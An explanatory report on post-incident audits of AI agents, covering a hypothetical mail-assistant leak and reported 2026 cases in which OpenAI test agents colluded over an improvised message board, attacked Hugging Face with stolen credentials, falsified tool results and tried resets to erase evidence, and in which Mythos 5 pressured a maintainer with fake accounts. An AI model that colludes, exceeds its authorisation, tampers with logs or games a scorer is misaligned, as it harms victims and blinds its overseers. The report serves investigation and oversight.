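# How AI systems and their operators are audited after a serious incident

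## What a post-incident audit tries to establish

A post-incident audit of an AI system examines an event in which the system caused serious harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside what its operator had authorised. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for it, whether or not it built the system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of such incidents as still nascent. Auditors take much of their method from older industries. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from "human factors" methods, such as the scheme aviation investigators use to sort causes into four levels, from the unsafe act itself up to the habits of the organisation.

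### One leak, four causes

In a hypothetical case, a firm runs an office assistant, built on a large language model, that can read the staff's mail, open documents on the shared drive and send messages. An employee asks it to summarise the week's correspondence about a merger. The assistant writes the summary, but it also emails the draft contract and the board minutes to an address outside the firm, although nobody asked it to.

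An assistant of this kind is an agent, meaning an AI model that runs in a loop with tools for taking actions. The model writes a request, for example to open a file. The surrounding software, or scaffolding, carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. The loop continues until the task ends. At least four causes could have produced the leak.

One of the week's emails may have contained a line of white text on a white background telling any AI system that read it to forward the contract. This is prompt injection, in which a system treats text, images or sound in the material it processes as an instruction. Ezell and colleagues discuss a real example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The invented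 firm would delete the email, improve its filtering of incoming text, and check whether the agent had copied the instruction into its own memory or files, where the agent would read it again the next week.

The fault may also lie in the model. Someone may have tampered with the training data to teach it to send out whatever documents it has open whenever a certain phrase appears, such as an oddly formed invoice number. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Deleting the email that contained the phrase removes one trigger but leaves the backdoor in place. The firm has to replace or retrain the model, and so does every other firm that uses it.

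It is also possible that nobody planted anything. Developers reward a model during training for completing tasks, and the model may learn to complete them by any means that works. The outside address might belong to a former adviser who wrote half the correspondence, and the agent might have sent him the papers to get a better summary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has experimental evidence that training can produce such a disposition. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, it trained a model on 80 of its own practice environments in which the model could collect the reward without doing the task properly. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked outside infrastructure and altered its own reward function. Anthropic saw nothing comparable from the same model before that training. The experiment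 was artificial, since the company had picked the environments for this flaw, but it had also found faulty rewards, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of the environments it was actually using. Developers repair a learned disposition by fixing the training and then retraining the model.

The simplest explanation is a configuration error. An administrator may have entered the outside address in the staff directory, or allowed the agent to send external mail when it only needed to read mail. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among the conditions that lead to incidents. If the agent treated the recipient as a colleague because the directory listed him as one, there may be nothing wrong with the model, and the error can be fixed in an afternoon.

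Causes can also combine. The permission to send external mail contributes to the leak in all four versions of the story, because the agent could not have leaked documents that way without it. Withdrawing the permission therefore stops the leak whatever else was wrong. That makes it an excellent emergency measure, but it does little to diagnose the problem, since a backdoor or a disposition would remain and could take effect through another tool.

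The incidents of summer 2026 had mixed causes. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* compared several hacks by AI agents that looked similar but began under different conditions. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment, an outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access open in tests of Anthropic's models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, attributed the incidents involving the company's models to both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' conduct.

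### Three questions

An audit has to answer three questions:

1. What happened?
2. Why did it happen?
3. Is the cause still present?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. In the EchoLeak case, for example, the public advisories described what happened but left out the details that would show how and why Copilot complied. Ezell and colleagues could therefore only suggest possible causes: scaffolding that failed to filter the email, an inbox open to strangers, and a model that either failed to tell the hidden command from a user's request or recognised it and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and documentation of the defences before and after Microsoft's patch to judge whether the patch was adequate and how much risk remained.

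In the office case, the investigators would start from the transcript, which records the inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs of one agent run. The written reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The investigators can then try a replay, which means feeding the recorded inputs to the same system, with the same model version and settings, to see whether it does the same thing again. A single replay proves little, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and may act differently on identical input.

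Investigators use resampling to account for the randomness. They return to a recorded point, say just before the agent opened the contract, and generate a hundred new continuations. They then edit the transcript, generate a hundred more, and compare how often the agent sends the files out. Suppose it sends them in 60 runs with the suspicious email and 2 without it (these figures, like the firm, are invented). The email clearly matters, but that may be because it contained a hidden order or because it contained the trigger for a backdoor in the model. To tell which, the investigators remove the order but leave the odd invoice number, which could be the trigger. If the agent still sends the files about as often, they have more reason to suspect a backdoor. If it stops, the order was probably the cause.

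The same procedure shows why the permission is a poor guide. Once the investigators withdraw it, every version produces zero leaks, so they have to count the agent's attempts to send instead. If the agent still tries in 60 runs out of 100, whatever caused the attempts is still present.

Investigators with access to the model's internals can also measure and partly interpret its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They might look for signs that the model represented the recipient as an outsider while it was writing that he was a colleague.

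### Events and motives

Part of the audit is forensic and tries to establish facts about events and records, such as which account sent which file and when, which version of the model was running, and whether the log is complete. Another part is loosely psychological and tries to establish what the system took to be true, what it was aiming at, and how it is likely to act in other situations.

AISI (2026) investigated what happened and why in separate stages after its own tests went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI first published an incident report describing the events and its response, then in October published a study of why the model had acted this way. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting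 real people* reports that the model would agree that an attack was harmful and then proceed with it. No method can yet establish a model's motive as firmly as a reliable log can establish when a file was transferred. The researchers warned that written reasoning alone cannot show exactly what drove a model's actions, and said they would need more information about its training and further experiments to find out.

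This report uses words such as "belief", "aim" and "motive" to explain and predict behaviour. For example, auditors can test the claim that the office agent sent files to the recipient because it believed he was a colleague. If they mark him as an outsider in the directory, the agent should stop sending him files; if it continues, that belief was not the cause. Such explanations don't settle whether the system is conscious, and an audit doesn't need to. Ezell and colleagues make the same qualification about "cognitive errors", their category for failures to notice an input, understand it, choose well among actions, or carry out the choice. They use the term for observable flaws in what an agent produces or does, without assuming a human-like mind.

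### The investigation METR proposed

In July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, METR set out what a thorough inquiry should cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems for catastrophic risks, asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. METR's own Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases fabricating results or covering their tracks.

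METR's questions fall under two heads. On the scope and character of the misbehaviour:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop over the course of the incident?
- Did the agent take active steps to deceive people?
- Did different instances of the model collude?
- Would the agent have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances?

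On the root cause:

- Can investigators trace the misbehaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that strengthened it?
- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned countermeasures reliably address the root cause?

Questions about the scope and character of an incident are partly about the agent's psychology, though most of them sound forensic. METR (2026) uses two scales to describe character in its June progress report. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits, and deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Because overreach has to be knowing, an office agent that sent files to an outsider it mistook for a colleague would score low, while one that recognised him as an outsider and sent the same files would score higher. Auditors cannot tell from any record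 of the incident whether an agent would have done worse in other circumstances, so somebody has to run experiments to find out.

Even the developer may have trouble finding the root cause. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious to OpenAI, which could only suggest that several changes to training, each of which had seemed beneficial, had together caused the problem. When causes combine in this way, a search for a single faulty training run will fail.

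METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants them to be able to interview staff and to have either complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident. To learn how often similar incidents occurred during training, they should be able to search the training data with classifiers, here AI models given written instructions on what to look for. For a deeper inquiry, METR suggests ablation, which here means removing part of the training data, training again, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower initial investigations could supply the basic facts sooner.

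The list emphasizes training. It would cover a hidden email or a wrong permission only under "conditions" and "safeguards", so an auditor of the invented firm would want to add questions about the operator. Practice has also lagged behind the proposal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes its inquiry at OpenAI that August, left earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remediation out of scope, so it did not cover much of an audit's second and third questions.

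### The kinds of evidence

Different records help identify different causes. In the scheme of Ezell and colleagues, a log of changes to the system helps investigators find faults in its design or training, and information about tools helps them understand the conditions under which the agent worked. The model's written reasoning can help with both, and with identifying cognitive errors, so it is the most tempting record to rely on.

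In September 2026, Anthropic revised its earlier view that break-ins by its models were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It conceded that it had made strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed. The company now distinguishes methods that depend on the model's own account from methods that do not. Reading the chain of thought and asking follow-up questions work only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly. Resampling and measuring activations don't depend on this, but their results are sensitive to technical detail and more open to interpretation. Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience reading them. That reason would carry less weight if investigators suspected the model of deceiving them.

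| Evidence | What it can answer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, messages and logs | What the system did, in what order, and what reasons it wrote down | Records may be incomplete or false: METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated |
| Sensor recordings from vehicles and robots | What was near the machine and how it moved | Sensors miss things, and a recording of a movement does not give the reason for it |
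| Replay and resampling | Which inputs made a difference, and how often the behaviour recurs | The reconstruction differs from the original situation, and misbehaviour earlier in the transcript may carry the model along |
| The system's own account | What explanation it offers, and where to look next | Answers change with the wording of the question, and a plausible guess looks like knowledge |
| Activations | Whether the internal state fits what the system wrote | Tools that put activations into words can invent content |
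| Searches for remaining instructions and backdoors | Whether a known kind of cause is still present | A search that finds nothing may have missed what was there |
| Evidence about the operator | Who set the permissions, which safeguards were active, what staff knew | The operator holds most of the records and may have little incentive to share them |

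## Transcripts, messages and the victim's logs

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI held the transcripts of its agents and the messages they had sent one another, and Hugging Face held the logs of the machines the agents had broken into. Investigators worked from both sets of records, so the case shows what each kind can establish and how far one can be used to check the other.

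The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent receives a target program with a known weakness and has to use that particular weakness to get in and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. An automatic scorer then passes or fails the run. METR cites the benchmark developers' estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into by the intended route.

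Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and meant each to work alone. But they shared one internal server, which supplied software packages. Some agents found that they could create folders on this server and that other agents could read the folder names, so they used the names as messages. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas, starting what became the main message board.

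### Rebuilding events from OpenAI's records

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, began with a copy of the storage area that had served as the board. It contained about 20 million files and folders. The agents had started their messages with "zz" so that they would appear first in their usual tool for reading the folder, which listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. Filtering for "zz" left about 1.2 million entries. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million and found much cheating on tests, but nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

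Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files. The board limited the length of an entry, so agents sharing a file cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted them one by one. METR grouped entries that had the same opening characters, put them in numerical order, joined them and tried to open the result as a file. This identified 5,855 files, which accounted for more than a million entries. Of these files, 4,489 could be decoded. There were also about 63,000 single messages. With an allowance for items that the search patterns missed, the total came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

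OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for their writers in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the collection held roughly 30% of the activity. The selection was also skewed, because a search for intrusion steps favours agents that carried them out over agents that organised the work, hesitated or stayed away.

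OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address, which brought the collection to about 1,300 transcripts. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to an agent that had probably written them. METR concluded that the agents in the collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, although it could see only a little over 90% because individual transcripts had gaps.

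The transcripts gave a rough start and end time for each run but no times for the actions in between. Investigators need the order of events to tell, for example, whether one agent could have copied an idea from another. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced. If an agent learned that it was 10:00 and, forty steps later, that it was 10:20, METR would assign the tenth step a time of 10:05.

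The investigators checked these estimates in two ways. First they removed one anchor at a time and predicted it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions fell within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because anchors tend to cluster and a removed one usually had others close by. METR then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, ten at anchors and ten between them. The anchors were right to within seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample, and METR still expects some of the times near the start or end of a transcript to be hours off.

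Timing errors of a few minutes don't change the main sequence of events, because its steps are hours apart. They matter more when the question is who acted first. One of METR's searches found an agent that seemed to have altered a record before the message board existed. METR concluded that a wrong timestamp, a misordered transcript or a misclassification was a more likely explanation.

### Who read what

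The messages were long strings of capitals and abbreviations that people mostly did not understand out of context, though other agents seemed to grasp them at once. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in some project, and learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

To recover the context, METR had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts in sections short enough to process at once. From each section, the model selected the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important messages the agent read and acted on, and briefly explained each from the surrounding text. Matching the two lists produced a database of messages with known writers and readers. It contains about 110,000 entries, more than the number of messages agents posted, partly because it includes messages they tried and failed to post.

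Links of this kind help investigators tell copying from coincidence. On 9 July an agent created a folder as its personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later a second agent, struggling with the clutter on the board, reasoned that it might introduce a new convention and made its own mailbox. METR considers this a separate invention. The first clear case of copying came about eight hours later, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention.

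The attack on Hugging Face spread in a similar way. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a flaw that let it read files on a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the result and posted instructions. A third stopped its current task, raised an alert and set aside a place on the board to organise the work. Hundreds of others followed within hours.

METR used simple text patterns to classify the messages by form. On the whole board, it counted about 37,600 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,300 questions and requests, 6,800 reports of results and 3,900 messages that coordinated work, such as asking others to wait. To classify the messages by purpose, it used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which sorted them into 56 kinds of work. The model was poor at telling attempts to alter logs from attempts to trick the scorer, so METR merged the two groups.

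GPT-5.6 Sol also searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or deceiving people. It explained each example it found and rated it from 1 to 5. The investigators read many messages themselves, but they read only selected passages of the transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). An AI analyst had usually chosen these passages, and AI analysts also make mistakes.

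### What the agents did

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents leave a definite trace when they use the board, but the count of attackers comes from one of the twelve searches and depends on a model's judgement about what counts as taking part. About 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

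Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag by the wrong route. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags. Instead they spent days looking for a way around the check they expected. Some tried to build easier copies of the target programs, and others worked on altering logs or interfering with the scorer.

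The agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had login credentials. On 10 July an agent found some exposed online. The attack itself began the next morning. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in, and by the afternoon about 60% of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face.

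At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had rated the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why but suspects that an outside process killed them. The agents probably stopped before they could submit their work, so nobody knows whether the plan would have succeeded.

### Why they did it

The first public explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) on 29 July, was that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent downloaded a private archive belonging to CyberGym, a closely related test, which is consistent with this explanation. But a download looks the same in a log whether the agent wants the answers or wants to learn how answers are marked.

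METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. It had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, and label every reason stated in each agent's written reasoning.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or access to it | 97 |
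| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two explanations are hard to separate on this evidence alone, since nearly all the agents mentioned the scorer and nearly all mentioned solutions or earlier attempts. When an analyst had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Even that split is uncertain, because an agent that reads the record of another agent's attempt may want the solution or may want to see how the scorer treated it. METR says the two motives are often ambiguous, and it had no time to check the labels closely.

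The agents' situation supports a better argument. They already had the flags, so a stolen flag would have been of little use. Many were also confident that their task was impossible, in which case there was no legitimate solution to steal. They believed they lacked a way to make a flag look honestly earned. Some of their actions fit this explanation too. One of the busiest coordinators, an agent called PHASEONE[big], ordered a search for any connection between Hugging Face's systems and the machines that ran the ExploitGym targets. When the search found none, the agent appeared to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may instead have run out of budget.

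The later account corrects the emphasis of the first but does not show the first to be false. OpenAI's own report, published the same day as METR's, still describes the agents as inferring that Hugging Face might host solutions. The emphasis matters for prevention. If agents want answers, developers can guard the answer keys better, but if they are trying to get past an imagined check, it may help more to remove the impossible tasks or tell the agents how the scoring works.

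Investigators have some reason to take the agents' written reasoning at face value. The agents put great effort into altering the record of their actions, and in some transcripts they succeeded. They made no similar effort to disguise their thoughts, even though a scorer that read the full transcript would have seen those too. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. METR isn't sure why the agents behaved this way, but notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have learned to treat this text as something that scorers ignore. If the agents expected no reader, they had less reason to write for one. An agent may still have written down one reason and acted on another.

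METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined hoping to find something interesting. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that, even if everything failed, the logs there might contain "novel exploration". The agents' reasons for joining varied. An agent that began looking for credentials on 10 July had to think of a use for them, while one that arrived the next day found hundreds of others already at work and could take up a task without much thought.

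The agents' reasoning gives clearer evidence of whether they knew they were out of bounds. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that they often knew. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. METR's scale of overreach requires this kind of knowledge. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another decided that it would be wrong to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

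### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to work without any of this. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's monitoring caught the intrusion. A language model sorts through security signals, and several of them together pointed to a compromise. The company then used AI analysts to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

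The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried to use for its investigation refused the work, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. METR's investigators had similar trouble until OpenAI turned the filters off for them.

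Hugging Face's July disclosure was right about how the attacker got in, the spread over a weekend and the use of autonomous agents, but Hugging Face could not identify the attacker. It thought the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without safeguards. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observes that OpenAI's admission on 21 July explained the missing safeguards, which OpenAI had deliberately switched off for the test.

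On 27 July Hugging Face published a fuller technical timeline. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its main figures, about 17,600 attacker actions in about 6,280 clusters between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) gives a daily count.

| Day in July | Actions that Hugging Face reconstructed |
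|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

The peak on 11 July matches the message board traffic, which was also heaviest that day. The transcripts also fit Hugging Face's report that it shut the attackers out on 13 July. METR found transcripts from about that time in which agents discovered that their credentials no longer worked.

Such agreement is valuable because the two sets of records can be wrong for different reasons. An agent that controls the computer it runs on may be able to change that computer's records, but this doesn't change a log that another company keeps. If a transcript showed a harmless command at the moment the victim's log showed a stolen file, investigators would know that something was wrong with the transcript. They can also use the victim's log to check the records the operator chooses to hand over. The victim's log is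 the better record of damage, because an agent may not detect what it has broken.

The two companies first matched their records on 20 July. OpenAI was investigating an alert on its own systems and had no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they warned the company. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own incident response. It had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Any one of these matches might have been a coincidence, but together they were hard to explain unless both companies were investigating the same incident.

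However, only part of the Hugging Face timeline comes from the victim's own logs. The passage in Schneier on Security explains that the company recovered many of the actions from logs the agents had left on an outside computer they used as a staging post, then matched them with records from its own platform. That probably explains why the timeline includes 3,779 actions on 9 July, a day before any agent is known to have found working Hugging Face credentials. noze labels that day's activity as the escape from the test environment and the setting up of remote control. Logs from a machine the agents were using are more open to interference than Hugging Face's own.

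The agents may have been able to alter even Hugging Face's own logs. OpenAI reports that they gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines and rights equivalent to an administrator's over a connected group of its machines. An intruder with that much access can often edit logs stored locally. Logs that a machine sends straight to separate storage are safer. For each log, an investigator has to ask where it was stored and which accounts could write to it at the time.

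The published accounts also draw on one another. METR took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines, so its agreement with them on those points isn't independent confirmation. Where the accounts are independent, they don't always match. For what seems to be the same discovery on 10 July, METR reports that the agent found two working credentials, while OpenAI reports 14 in a public dataset. Both could be true if the agent couldn't use most of the 14, but an audit would need to resolve the difference, because the owner of every exposed credential should replace it.

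### A smaller body of evidence

AISI's August 2026 incident report, on the tests in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, covers 122 runs. METR had about ten times as many transcripts.

Investigators can read a small number of runs more closely, but they are more likely to miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something alarming in one run out of 500, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 22% in 122 independent runs and about 93% in 1,300. Investigators who find no example of a behaviour in 122 runs have learned little more than that it is uncommon in those conditions.

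The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which the ones at OpenAI were not. Hundreds of agents read the same posts and copied the same techniques, so the 700 attackers did not make 700 separate decisions to attack. A smaller number of isolated runs could give a better estimate of how often an agent would attack unprompted. AISI's 122 runs may not have been isolated either, since METR links to AISI's report when noting that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Before calculating a rate from any set of runs, investigators have to establish which agents could read one another's messages.

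## Missing records, altered records and unreliable readers

A finding drawn from logs can be wrong because the records are missing, falsified or misread. All three problems came up in the investigations of summer 2026, and investigators found several instances only when they rechecked their earlier work.

### Estimating what is missing

When METR first checked how complete its transcripts were, it found the writers of only 3 of the 15 sampled messages about the attack.

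Fifteen is a very small sample. If the early collection had held the writers of only 5% of such messages, a random sample of 15 would have produced three or more matches about 4% of the time. If it had held the writers of 45%, the sample would have produced three or fewer about as often. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 48%, so the test showed little more than that the collection probably held less than half of the activity.

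The search also missed records that were in the collection. When OpenAI looked more closely for the same 15 messages, it found the writers of six. The 20% figure therefore reflected both gaps in the collection and mistakes by the AI analyst that did the search. OpenAI then drew 2,000 random messages, kept about 300 that very clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of them. The sampling error for 300 messages is only about five percentage points either way. METR notes that this search probably missed some matches too, which fits OpenAI's summary figure of roughly 30%.

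METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action in its final collection of about 1,300 transcripts, and six more to a probable writer. With 99 of 100 messages traced to a writer, the true share could be as low as 94.6%, so this sample alone doesn't quite support METR's claim of "well over 95%". METR also estimates that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity, and the 93 exact matches give a confidence interval of 86% to 97% for that share.

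These percentages measure activity, and an auditor can't convert them into a percentage of agents. A sample of messages gives the most weight to the agents that posted the most. Suppose 1,000 agents posted 70 messages each and another 200 posted one each. A collection missing all 200 quiet agents would still include the agents that wrote 99.7% of the messages. METR is partly protected against this because OpenAI selected the final transcripts by searching for the board's address, which should also find many agents that read the board but posted little.

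The sample came from the main board, so it excludes conversations held elsewhere. Agents had set up another board on the same server five hours earlier, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on that server. METR found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

Many of the gaps within transcripts came from resets. A reset returned an agent's computer and memory to an earlier state and removed the steps in between from its transcript, but anything the agent had posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending. Other transcripts stopped too early. METR found a message that an agent had apparently posted two hours after its transcript ended.

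Some agents that had obtained a flag by a forbidden route tried to exploit these gaps by triggering a reset that would remove the evidence. METR saw no attempt succeed, but a successful reset might also have erased the record of the attempt. METR's main reason for thinking none succeeded is that the agents discussed their efforts at length on the board and kept reporting failure.

### Falsified records

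At least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts contain tool results that agents falsified. In one, the agent tells its computer to print the word REAL, and the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this sort, and none that hid a significant action. The agents were practising for the scorer they expected to face. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

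The count of 96 is a minimum because the AI classifier METR used to find the cases missed several that the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the board. METR also looked for subtler falsification and found none. It argues that the gap between crude tests and tampering that leaves no trace is wide, and that it would have expected to see some cases in between.

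That argument is reasonable if agents use each method as soon as they have it, as most of these did. It is less reassuring about an agent that saves a good method for later. The methods also improved quickly. On 9 July agents could add false text to a real result, and by the morning of 11 July they could make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another.

Agents had much less success with records they had already made. They often edited or deleted log files on their own machines, but this did not change what the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately. Several agents worked this out, and one described the files it could reach as "not source of truth."

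The message board had weaker protection, since any agent could write to it. OpenAI did not copy its contents until 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the server. METR thinks agents probably did not alter the board in any way that mattered, because they had little reason to and METR never saw one succeed in deleting a message. However, it had no transcripts from those last days and could not rule out such changes.

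Authorship is uncertain too, because the name in a message is whatever the writer typed. On the morning of 13 July, some agents began to add cryptographic signatures, which show that the writer held a particular secret key. METR's list of 19 signing identities accounts for 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. To identify who wrote the rest, investigators had to find the action that produced each message.

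### Tamper-evident logs

Operators can make a log harder to alter and make any changes easier to notice. The simplest measure is to send each entry immediately to separate storage, where the agent's machine can add entries but cannot change or delete them. An intruder then has to break into a second system to rewrite the log.

A hash chain lets auditors check whether anyone has altered a log. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the logging software computes each new fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint.

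As a simplified example, suppose a log records how many files an agent sent out each hour, and the first two entries are 12 and 45. Each entry gets a fingerprint, calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the new entry and keeping the last two digits. The first fingerprint is 12, the same as the first entry. The second is 29, the last two digits of 7 × 12 + 45 = 129. An intruder later changes the 45 to a 5.

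| Hour | Files sent | Fingerprint | Files sent after tampering | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 5 | 89 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 53 |

The third entry's fingerprint changes from 33 to 53, even though the intruder did not touch that entry, because it depends on the second entry. An auditor who has kept the number 33 somewhere safe can tell that the log has changed. The toy rule is easy to cheat, since changing the 45 to 145 also gives 29. For hash functions used in real systems, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute that produces the same fingerprint.

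A chain can't reveal tampering if the intruder controls all of it, because the intruder can change an entry and then recompute every later fingerprint. The operator therefore has to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to a place the intruder can't write to, perhaps at another company. If the operator does this every minute, the intruder can change at most the last minute of entries without causing a mismatch with the copies. The copies also reveal deletions from the end of the chain, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the shorter chain is still valid.

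These measures do not correct an entry that was false when it was recorded. The agents at OpenAI falsified tool results before the recording system received them, so a hash chain would have preserved the false results. To detect false entries, investigators need an independent record, such as the victim's log or one from the network equipment that carried the agent's traffic.

A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. METR traced one message to a program that an agent had left running in the background. The program posted the message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. The transcript included the command that started the program but nothing the program did later.

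### How well AI analysts read

METR estimates that its AI analysts used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages of reports, so the investigators could not properly check all of the analysts' work.

They did catch some serious errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up. A third searched the transcripts for anything interesting, and many of its claims proved unfounded when checked, although it did find some real conflicts between agents. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and expects that other errors remain.

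The analysts' findings also depended on what the investigators asked for. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool results. The investigators came across some while following up that search, then searched specifically for tampering and found the 96 transcripts. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten examples, but at least four were false alarms.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models diagnose failures when the right answer is known. It used logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time,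 and some methods did worse than random guessing.

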